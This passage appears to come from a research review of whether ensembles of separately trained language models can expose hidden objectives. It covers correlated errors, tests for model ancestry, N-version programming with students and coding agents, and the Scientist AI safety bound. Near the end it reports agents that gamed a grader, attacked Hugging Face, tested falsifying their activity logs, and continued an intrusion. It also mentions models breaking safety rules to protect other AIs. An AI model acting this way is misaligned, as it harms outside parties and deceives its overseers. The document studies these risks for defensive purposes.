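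They wanted to predict which pairs would fail together without giving them the tests. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured how well a file-compression program could shorten the answers of two models together. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of text $x$, and $xy$ is one text followed by the other, the distance is

$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

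Two answers that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 190 bytes together have a distance of 0.75. If the answers share many phrases, the compressor can reuse them, and the distance falls. Tieman and Markou then repeated the calculation on scrambled text to remove the part of the distance that came from character frequencies.

More distant pairs failed together less. The excess agreement on wrong answers, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Even the most distant pairs failed together more than chance predicts. Ordinary similarity of meaning made almost no difference, with an excess of 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar meanings and 0.139 for those with the least. The method needs only the models' text, so a builder could use it to choose among closed models. But the association was weak (a rank correlation of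 −0.216 with other factors held fixed), and nobody has yet tested ensembles built this way.

Other recent work found similar results on questions without fixed options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.59 between two different models, compared with 0.91 between two answers from one model. By the formula for the effective number of members, thirty different models would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Models from one family were not detectably more alike than models from different families, unlike in the regression by Kim and colleagues.

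*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At the average correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Events that would surprise any forecaster cause part of this correlation, but the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Neither result covers long pieces of work. Programs written by coding agents from several vendors are a better test of those.

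### How separate builders end up with related models

Models from separate organizations can become related in at least four ways, most commonly by training on overlapping text. C4, FineWeb-Edu and much of Dolma, the corpora in several experiments above, all come from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and companies that crawl the web themselves collect many of the same pages. Errors in the tests would also make models seem related, but in the experiment on rough estimates, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answer keys changed the typical error by only about 5%.

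A company may also train on another company's outputs, deliberately or because model-written text has spread across the web. This passes on the other model's answers and mistakes. Subliminal learning could add hidden traits, but it is much weaker between unrelated models, so the visible content of the outputs is probably the greater concern.

Fine-tuning may also make models from separate organizations similar. Developers who pay people to write and rank answers may hire through the same contractors, follow similar instructions or use the same public data sets. They would then train their models to please similar groups of people. The steeper trend among instruction-tuned models fits this explanation, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests similar human-feedback training as one possible cause of the correlations it reports. The evidence is indirect, because neither team traced a shared supplier.

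Models from separate organizations are most closely related when one organization starts from another's open checkpoint. In its January 2025 release notes for the R1 reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek stated that it had made six smaller models by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. An ensemble of one of DeepSeek's Qwen-based models and the Qwen model it was fine-tuned from contains models from two companies but only one pretraining run. DeepSeek's Qwen-based and Llama-based models come from separate pretraining runs but were both fine-tuned on R1's answers.

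DeepSeek disclosed this, but not every relationship is public. In early 2024 a language model called Miqu-70B leaked from the French company Mistral, and later tests of its parameters showed that it was derived from Llama 2.

### Testing the parameters for a shared ancestor

Those tests are by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They call two models independent if training began from separately drawn random parameters. Their test relies on the fact that the neurons within a layer start out interchangeable, and ordinary training treats them all alike. If two models began separately, neuron 5 in one has no special relation to neuron 5 in the other. A fine-tuned copy, however, keeps its neurons in their original places. The test has four steps:

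1. Compare every neuron in a layer of one model with every neuron in the same layer of the other.
2. Pair the neurons so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, with neuron 1 matched to neuron 1 and so on.
4. Calculate how likely so orderly a pairing would be if the models were independent, then combine the results from all the layers.

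If a layer had only ten neurons, unrelated models would produce a perfectly ordered pairing once in 3.6 million cases, and real layers have thousands of neurons. The resulting probability, or p-value, is exact and does not depend on either model's training data.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as the smallest Llama. It identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model whose parameters were trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. Meta's Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, gave predictions further from Llama 2's than some independently trained models did. The test also found no relationship between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so one company's successive models may come from separate pretraining runs.

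The exact test requires the parameters of both models, and the models must have the same architecture. Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the test by shuffling the model's neurons, which leaves its outputs unchanged. A second version handles shuffling by taking two sets of parameters that belong to the same neurons in each layer and using each set separately to match one model's neurons to the other's. If the models are related, the two matchings agree, because any shuffle has to move both sets together. This version also works across architectures and can detect single borrowed layers, such as those that the hybrid model StripedHyena took from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. Its p-values are not exact, but across 141 independent model pairs they behaved like valid p-values.

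Neither version reveals whether one model descends from the other or both from a third. Both versions detect only inherited parameters, so a negative result does not rule out other shared influences. Two models that learned from identical text, or from one another's outputs, count as independent if they started separately. The test can also flag models as related when they disagree widely. The earliest branches in the experiment by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues differed from their parents about as much as separate runs did, but their parameters were still clearly correlated, so the test would probably mark them as related. A builder should therefore treat a positive result as a reason to compare the models' answers.

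### Testing the answers alone

Most commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that uses only this access to check whether one model was derived from another. The tester sends a suspect model and its possible parent the same short, random prompts, excluding those with an obvious continuation, and counts how often the two produce the same next token. The tester then compares the suspect in the same way with several control models that are similar to the possible parent but unrelated to the suspect. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches each control, the test reports a relationship.

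For example, if the suspect matches the possible parent on 550 of 1,000 prompts and the best control on 400, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it matches the best control on 540, the result shows nothing. No fixed threshold would work in both cases, because unrelated models agree to varying degrees.

On more than 600 public models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test flagged were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, so the test's accuracy on the largest commercial models is uncertain. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship, as can a developer who deliberately alters the outputs. Badly chosen controls distort the comparison, and models trained on similar data can look related when neither descends from the other. That last error may be useful to an auditor, because similar behavior is a problem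 whatever its origin.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a more recent test that also needs only text from the suspect model. But the test requires the possible parent's next-token probabilities, so it suits a developer looking for copies of its own model better than a customer comparing two closed ones. It also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to detect or filter the test's questions.

### The case for and against outside models

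The main argument for using several organizations is that their staff, code and decisions are separate. A bug in one company's reward code, an employee's tampering or a badly worded instruction to raters affects only that company's models, unless another company builds on them. Repeating one recipe with new seeds gives no such protection, since every run uses the same code and rewards. Companies' models also differ in lasting ways. Christian and colleagues found that the value biases of Llama and Gemma survived a good deal of identical preference training. The regressions also show lower error agreement between models from different companies, although the difference on HELM was only about two percentage points.

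However, the builder cannot be sure how the models are related. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of pairs of commercial models share an undisclosed ancestor. Five models form ten pairs, so if the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one pair has a shared ancestor would be about 40%. A test for shared ancestry that misses a tenth to a fifth of cases would reduce that chance but not eliminate it.

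Outside models also vary in quality. The weakest may overlook faults that the others catch, and may raise false alarms by getting ordinary cases wrong. Choosing only the best models avoids this, but accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. In the simulated job market, firms hired the best applicants when each used a recent, accurate model from a different company, even though those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones did. This favors choosing accurate models when the aim is good decisions on average. An auditor looking for a rare hidden objective has more reason to keep a weaker but unusual model.

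Finally, a vendor can alter the model behind an interface, withdraw it, or replace it with a version trained on another member's outputs. Earlier measurements of agreement and ancestry then no longer apply, so the builder has to repeat them after each change. The vendor also sets the price. With an open model, the builder can save a copy and run the tests on parameters, but other organizations can build on open models too, so hidden relatives are more likely.

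## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

Models from separate companies may share training text, hired raters or parameters, so it is hard to say which of these makes them fail together. Programmers who have never met share much less, and forty years ago software engineers measured how often such programmers make the same mistakes. They were studying N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978 and Eckhardt and Lee later analyzed. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification of what it must do, and a majority vote among the programs decides the output. Early estimates of the method's reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

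### Twenty-seven versions of a missile program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal version of the same program, which decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results using logical rules supplied with the input and produces 241 yes-or-no outputs, including the launch decision.

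The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a new set for each program, since a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already run several million test cases. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

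Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. Independent failures would have coincided about twice, but theirs coincided 325 times.

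*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that critics doubted whether Knight and Leveson's experiment on students applied to professionals. Knight and Leveson had pointed out that the student with the most experience of similar systems wrote a program that shared several faults with the others. Some advocates of N-version programming also attacked the experiment itself, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

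### Hard inputs, hidden errors and unclear instructions

About half of the faults in the 27 programs involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the students had to use a supplied comparison function with limited precision, and in borderline cases the answers differed. More than one student also made a mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of the same inputs.

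Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently unrelated errors that caused failures on the same inputs, because some special cases are difficult in several parts of the problem. They doubted that small changes in working conditions would do much to reduce these shared failures.

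Bishop adds that a program's structure can also cause joint failures. If a program combines several conditions with "or", a mistake in one shows only when all the others are false. Suppose two programs each get a condition wrong on 1% of inputs, independently, and the other conditions are all false on 10% of inputs. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both get the condition wrong on 0.01% of inputs and visibly fail together on 10% of those, or 0.001% of all inputs. That is ten times the rate expected if their visible failures were independent. Bishop estimates that this masking could multiply joint failures in the missile program by ten or even a hundred, which would make the program close to a worst case. Part of the excess in 1986 may therefore come from the problem's logic rather than from the students' similar thinking.

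Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults, since an earlier project had exposed and removed its ambiguities. In other experiments in Bishop's review, the specification did cause faults. In one, on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, it caused 12 of the 104 faults, including 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. In another, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote versions of a reactor protection program, and every fault that appeared when the versions ran side by side came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. But the teams often read the unclear passages differently, and five of the seven faults appeared in only one version.

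### Making the versions deliberately different

If programmers using the same methods find the same inputs hard, a manager can have the teams work differently, for example by using different languages or test procedures. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that using different methods can reduce joint failures. The argument uses the covariance formula for members from two different processes. Suppose a system works as long as one version does, and the manager has three equally good methods for producing five versions. Other things being equal, it is better to produce two versions with each of two methods and one with the third than to produce three with one method and one with each of the others.

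*Modelling software design diversity* adds that the quality of each method matters. Pairing a good method with a very different but poor one may give a worse result than writing both versions with the good method. Two mediocre methods whose failures overlap little may beat the two best methods.

Diversity can make majority voting less reliable. Suppose inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$ each come up 1% of the time. Program $A$ fails on $x$ and $y$, $B$ on $y$ and $z$, and $C$ on $x$ and $z$. Each program fails 2% of the time, but a majority of the three is wrong on all three inputs, or 3% of the time. Three copies of $A$ would fail only 2% of the time. However, the three different programs are ideal for finding faults by comparing answers, because whenever the majority is wrong, one program gives a different answer.

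### Coding agents and the same specification

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools to write, run and correct programs. They used five agent products (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed and 4 gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 were then tested on a million random inputs, as in 1986.

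| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The excess looks smaller in 2026, partly because the worst program fails so often that many of its failures would coincide with others by chance. That program accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Within single languages the excess is much larger. If failures were independent, the 13 Pascal programs would have failed together on about 3 inputs, the 17 Rust programs on 5 and the 18 Python programs on 24. The actual number was 419 in each language.

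One shared mistake probably explains this repeated number. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program that makes this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

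Ron and colleagues do not report how many programs failed on this set of 419 inputs, but their other figures imply about 18. If 18 is right, a majority vote of three programs fails on the set whenever at least two of them are among the 18, as in 5,406 of the 17,296 possible triples. In the experiment, 5,452 triples failed on at least one input.

Changing the agent reduced the overlap only somewhat. Ron and colleagues could calculate the correlation between two programs' failures only if both had failed at least once. Among 52 such pairs written by the same agent, 34 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Among 158 pairs written by different agents, 87 (55%) did. Failures were not positively correlated in 12% of the same-agent pairs and 32% of the different-agent pairs. These figures leave out the programs that never failed, including all 11 that Codex wrote, so they understate how much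 the choice of agent mattered. Changing the language didn't remove the overlap either, since 81 of 146 pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues do blame the specification for failures on two other conditions, which concern angles. It doesn't specify whether a program should measure the angle inside the corner or the one outside it. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it does in the limited-precision comparison, and programs written with one Gemini model failed as a result. The students who compared cosines made a similar mistake, which Knight and Leveson attributed to a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Whether to call such a passage ambiguous or merely hard depends partly on how much the reader is expected to know.

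### How much voting helped

Voting still improved reliability. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for majority votes of three, and 11,844 triples (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But much of the drop in the mean comes from outvoting one bad program, which accounts for 56% of all failures. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures each.

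Voting does not help when the members share a fault. A majority vote among any three of the 18 programs that failed on the same 419 inputs would fail on all 419. If programs with that failure rate failed independently, a vote of three would fail on about one in two million inputs. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, the average triple of the 1986 programs was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, but some triples were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

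Results from one specification may not generalize. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They left out problems that models nearly always solved or nearly always failed, and discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%.

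They also measured what share of the possible gain from voting the programs achieved, where the possible gain is what independent programs would get. For example, if single programs are right 80% of the time, independent ones would reach 90% by voting, and the actual vote reaches 84%, the share is 0.4. On the contest problems, average reliability rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with three and 91% with five, which are shares of 0.43 and 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, the shares were only 0.27 and 0.24. Using different languages helped a little, and using different prompts hardly helped at all.

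The gain from combining programs depended a good deal on which models wrote them. Combining programs by OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which was right 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the most reliable pair of models. A builder who cares only about correctness may therefore do better with several attempts by the strongest model than with a varied ensemble.

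Like the agreement scores for multiple-choice questions, these comparisons assume that every test is equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues separated edge cases from ordinary ones, which only partly solves this problem. They also did not use the largest models of the time, and the stronger models in their experiment overlapped less with the others.

The researchers read roughly 650 of the faulty programs and found more shared causes than the test results had suggested. On one problem about connections in a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same flaw. They relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how its values were arranged. Programs that share a flaw can therefore give different answers, so someone checking for disagreement can still find it when all the answers are wrong.

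### The task description as a common cause

The students worked independently, and those at different universities had different teachers, but their programs still failed on the same inputs because the students were solving the same problem from the same document. Neural networks that separate before their first update are in a similar position when they receive the same request. If the wording is misleading, or the task has a special case that is easy to overlook, several members may make the same mistake. Choosing a different branch point can't remove this cause, because the request arrives after training.

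A builder can vary the task description as well as the ensemble's members. Knight and Leveson describe a project whose members wrote two specifications independently in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote a program. In another project, one person wrote specifications in three languages, so all three could easily have contained the same misunderstanding. Bishop is unsure that multiple specifications are worth using routinely, because they may not be exactly equivalent. An auditor who has several people word a question for an ensemble would face the same difficulty, since some of the disagreement among the answers would come from the wording.

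### Voting and looking for a hidden objective

In Bishop's calculation for faulty programs, one dissenting member is easier to get than a correct majority. Let $p$ be the chance that a version has no fault, and assume that all faulty versions fail alike. A majority of three is then reliable with probability $p^2(3-2p)$, while a pair that stops the system whenever its members disagree is safe with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.5$, the probabilities are 50% and 75%. The Airbus A310 used such a pair to control its wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures.

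By the same arithmetic, if half of all training runs produced the same hidden objective, at least one of two independent runs would lack it 75% of the time. An auditor would still have to find an input on which the objective changes the answer. Both missile experiments used random inputs. If a triple has no failures on a million such inputs, its failure rate is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. A hidden objective might affect only rarer inputs, or inputs of a kind that the random generator never produces.

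Both experiments also had a reference program to identify wrong answers. An auditor usually has none and must rely on disagreement between programs, a method Knight and Leveson criticized. Some earlier projects had assumed an output was correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could have missed errors that the versions shared. Checking two of the 18 agent-written programs with the circle mistake against each other would have flagged none of the 419 inputs.

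Weak members can also raise false alarms. An auditor comparing the worst agent-written program with a correct one would see 10,469 disagreements, one for each of the worst program's failures, and would have to trace them to a programming error before looking for anything more serious.

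## The Scientist AI predictor and the stage at which a hidden goal could form

Ensemble members from separate training runs will rarely share a hidden objective that comes from accidents in individual runs, but they may all acquire one that comes from the training text or the rewards. Bengio and colleagues have worked out the case of accidental objectives in detail, for a model that so far exists mainly as a design.

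### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI in 2025 and published a formal safety argument for it in 2026. Its central network, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Predictor's training data and objective both differ from those of current language models.

The training data records most human writing as something a person said, not as a fact. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so on a certain date, but leave open whether the product is safe. A companion network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for the record. These must include the claim itself, and the Predictor learns to give each one a probability. The aim is for the Predictor to learn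 what explains human writing without learning to imitate the writers and their goals.

The training objective penalizes the Predictor for departing from the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a fixed prior belief and a fixed body of data. Nothing in training, including the choice of which checkpoint to keep, may depend on the effects of the model's answers in the world. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the Predictor is not trained by reinforcement learning. Developers may add effects they later observe to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

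Bengio and colleagues express this condition as a symmetry. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line at random, and publishing a forecast of "right" makes a step to the right more likely. If a Predictor treats mirror-image futures alike and its forecasts push the marker right at −3, they must push it left equally hard at +3, so they cannot steer it to +5 from both positions. They could still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The condition applies only to the training procedure, because a finished network may break the symmetry through ordinary errors.

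Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor also estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, and a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer. In the formal argument, the same network produces both the answer and the estimate of its harm. A Predictor is dangerous if its underestimates let through enough harmful answers to push the total risk above a set limit.

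### How often training would produce a dangerous Predictor

Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which a network is randomly drawn at the start of training. Bengio and colleagues sort the possible networks into bands with nearly the same training loss. Within each band, some share of the networks under $\mu$ is dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such share.

Training may favor dangerous networks within a band. The factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how many times larger it can make their share. At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is then at most

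$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Within any band, the dangerous share starts at no more than $R_{\text{shell}}$, and training can multiply it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. The share after training is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ in every band, and so is the average over the bands. If the worst band starts with four dangerous networks per million and training can multiply the share by 50, at most 0.02% of runs produce a dangerous Predictor.

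The factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ covers the whole training process, including its noise. Bengio and colleagues suggest that deliberately adding noise might lower it by keeping training from concentrating on dangerous networks by accident, but they have not tested this. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because no training signal depends on the consequences of the answers. Training could still favor dangerous networks by accident if danger correlated with something that affects the updates, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss. They propose checking whether such features predict danger among networks with similar losses.

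Their reason for expecting $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small is geometric. Serious harm would require many errors that all favor the same outcome. Suppose that a network's errors can vary in $d = 1{,}000$ independent directions, that $m = 10$ of them matter for a given harm, and that the network is dangerous if these ten account for at least a tenth of its squared error. If errors are equally likely to point in any direction, the ten account for 1% on average. Writing $v = 0.1$ and $b = m/d = 0.01$, the probability of reaching a tenth is at most

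$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(v\log\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right)\right],$$

which is about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. Training would have to multiply that share by more than $10^{29}$ to make one finished network in a hundred dangerous. Bengio and colleagues warn that the calculation can fail if the errors that matter lie in directions where the loss barely changes, because many more networks would then have them. If the ten directions accounted for a tenth of the error on average, the bound would give no protection at all.

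They also offer a rough example in which the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Harming 100 users might require it to miss danger at 100 points in each user's conversations. If each miss had a probability of 1% and the misses were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They assume independence only for illustration, but the result depends heavily on it. If one network in 10,000 had a general tendency to underrate the harm of flattery, that tendency could cause most of the misses at once. They answer that such a broad error would raise the loss, because they require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight. That makes the tendency less likely to survive training, but it doesn't show how quickly training would remove it.

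### What this implies for branching

Bengio and colleagues give their guarantee for a single Predictor and do not propose an ensemble. They leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact. They do suggest looking for dangerous Predictors in narrow loss bands by using independent random starts and training runs, since finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is not small.

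The formula still bears directly on ensembles, because members with separate random starts and separate training are separate draws from the same process, while copies of one checkpoint share a single draw up to the branch point. Suppose 1% of complete training runs produce a dangerous network. The table shows the consequences for five members under three assumptions about when the danger arises.

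| When the danger arises | All five members dangerous | Some dangerous, some not |
|---|---|---|
| After the members separate, independently in each | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Partly before: 2% of checkpoints lead to danger half the time | 0.06% | 1.9% |
| Entirely before the members separate | 1% | 0% |

Independent runs are more likely to include at least one dangerous member, but they almost never consist only of dangerous ones. An ensemble used as a guardrail could withhold an answer whenever any member predicted too much harm. This would protect users as long as one member gave an honest estimate, but it would also cause more false alarms. If five honest members each wrongly blocked 2% of harmless answers, independently of one another, together they would block about 9.6%.

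Yang and Park found that a new data order from the first step could change the outcome, so new starting parameters are not the only way to get a separate draw. Whether a branch gives a separate draw depends on how much of the outcome the shared training has already determined.

Separate runs also offer no protection against being wrong about the recipe. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 90% chance that a recipe produces a dangerous network in 0.1% of runs, and a 10% chance that it does so in 90% of runs. The chance that any one run is dangerous is then about 9%. If the auditor treated 9% as a known rate, the chance that five runs are all dangerous would come out at about 0.0006%. The correct figure is 5.9%, almost all of it from the possibility that the recipe is bad. This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula, with uncertainty about the recipe in place of variation in the difficulty of inputs.

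Gleave and Irving suggested comparing separately trained reward models, and Eisenstein and colleagues tried it. Lu and Bengio come closer to this idea than the original safety argument does, because their plan for overseeing AI agents allows "one or multiple independent supervisory models", with the Scientist AI Predictor as one example. They do not specify how early in training such models should separate. If one Predictor both proposed an action and judged its risk, both steps could contain the same error.

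### Three sources of a hidden goal

A hidden goal could come from chance, human text or rewards, and each source suggests a different branch point. The table entries are expectations based on the inheritance rule and the experiments described earlier. They all assume that someone tries an input on which the goal changes the answer. For branches before the end of pretraining, the last column also assumes that every member later receives the same rewards.

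| How the members differ | Chance during pretraining | Drives imitated from human text | Rewards after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copies, same rewards | No, unless fine-tuning removes the goal from some copies | No, with the same exception | Only if chance decides which copies learn the goal |
| Fine-tuned copies, different rewards | No, with the same exception | No, with the same exception | Yes, if only some of the rewards encourage the goal |
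| Branch partway through pretraining | Only if the goal forms after the branch | Unlikely | Only if chance decides |
| New seed, same corpus | Yes | Unlikely | Only if chance decides |
| New architecture, same corpus | Yes | Unlikely | Only if chance decides |
| New corpus | Yes | Only if one corpus encourages the goal and another does not | Only if chance decides |
| Separate organizations | Yes, unless the models share an ancestor | Sometimes | Often, unless the rewards are similar |

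A goal that arises by accident during pretraining is the easiest kind to expose, because any separate pretraining run will probably lack it. If the accident happens during fine-tuning, separately fine-tuned copies are enough to expose the goal without further pretraining. Branches taken after such a goal forms inherit it and earlier ones usually do not, so comparing branches taken at different points in the run could show roughly when it formed.

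Lu and Bengio think drives imitated from human writing could explain some misbehavior that does not help a model complete its task, such as breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. Almost any large body of text contains writing about loyalty and self-preservation, so a new seed is unlikely to produce an ensemble member without such drives.

Even so, a drive learned from text may take different forms in different models. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio argued that current language models answer as some persona would, even when they may represent the truth internally. Separate runs could settle on different personas. The lasting value biases that Christian and colleagues found may be an example, but Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their seeds, so the finding mainly supports using models from separate organizations.

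Changing how the data present human text may do more than changing the seed to keep ensemble members from sharing a hidden goal. One member could learn from ordinary text and another from records of who said what, as Scientist AI proposes. If imitation produces the hidden goal, the second member should be less likely to have it. But a fault in the program that converts text into those records could affect every member trained on its output. Bengio and colleagues have specified what this program must do but have not provided a finished version.

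Ensemble members trained on the same rewards for outcomes may all find the same unintended way to earn them, however early they separated, so this is the weakest case for using compute on new pretraining runs. Copies of one checkpoint trained on different rewards could reveal more with less compute, as long as the rewards do not share a loophole.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify the source of unwanted behavior. According to Lu and Bengio, OpenAI's agents were supposed to break into test programs and retrieve secret codes, but they found a way to calculate the codes instead. They expected the automatic grader to reject calculated codes, so they attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader checked only whether the code was correct. Lu and Bengio classify the behavior as reward hacking, but one agent also noted in its reasoning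 that its peers were already doing the same, which is an excuse humans make too. The incident alone cannot establish whether the behavior came from rewards, from imitating human excuses, or from both.

### How much unintended behavior varies between runs

Experiments that repeat one training recipe have found both large and small differences between the resulting models, depending on what behavior the training data leave undetermined. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned a hundred copies of BERT, which differed widely on trick sentences because the training data rarely distinguished a grammatical strategy from counting shared words.

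Seeds seem to matter less when fine-tuning itself favors the unwanted behavior. In the 2025 experiment on fine-tuning and safety, every copy became more harmful than its parent, and harmfulness varied only moderately between seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise observed the preference for lists with each reward model they used individually. An ensemble would have exposed the shortcut in the BERT experiment much more easily than the preference for lists.

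None of these experiments measured a hidden goal. Yang and Park's is the closest in scale to the argument about random starts. Their 278 pretraining runs ended with similar losses, but only some of the networks could generalize on the new task. This shows that networks with similar losses can behave very differently. It is only weak evidence of how many would be dangerous, though, because the ability to generalize was useful and required no coordinated errors.

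Agents can also behave differently without any difference in training. Lu and Bengio report that about 700 of about 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that about 7% of the agents examined had tested a way to falsify their activity records. Tests of a single agent could easily have missed the falsification. But the agents were not independent, since they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and some copied others. In separate incidents at Anthropic, an older Claude model continued an intrusion after recognizing that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. These are single examples from different situations, but they suggest that comparing generations from one company can be useful.

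An auditor measuring the effect of a training seed therefore has to run each trained model many times on the same inputs and compare their rates of bad behavior. If two models both misbehave in 7% of attempts, a single attempt from each will still give different results about 13% of the time.

### Objections to the argument about random starts

Shared text is the most serious problem for ensembles, but Scientist AI raises a related one because its training moves every Predictor toward the same posterior. If the data or the prior are misleading, better training will make the members agree more closely on the same wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their guarantee cases where someone has engineered the prior or data collection to cause harm. They also assume, without proving it, that the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail. An ensemble of Predictors cannot check that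 assumption, because all members that reach that posterior will give the same answers. Finding an error in the posterior would require evidence from outside the training data.

The argument about $\mu$ may also fail for large networks. It assumes that a network's errors can vary in a huge number of directions, based on the number of questions the network can answer. But a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible questions, so its errors on related questions tend to move together. A large network might learn a single strategy that produces thousands of coordinated errors without thousands of separate accidents. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a network with such a strategy must depart from the posterior on the questions that matter for safety, and that such patterns should still be rare among networks with the same loss. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture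 they have not established for any specific scenario.

The relevant share is also hard to measure. Networks with random parameters almost never predict well, so sampling them would yield almost no examples from the low-loss bands where trained networks lie. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states exist at rarely visited energy levels. They warn that such tests could refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare but could not prove it.

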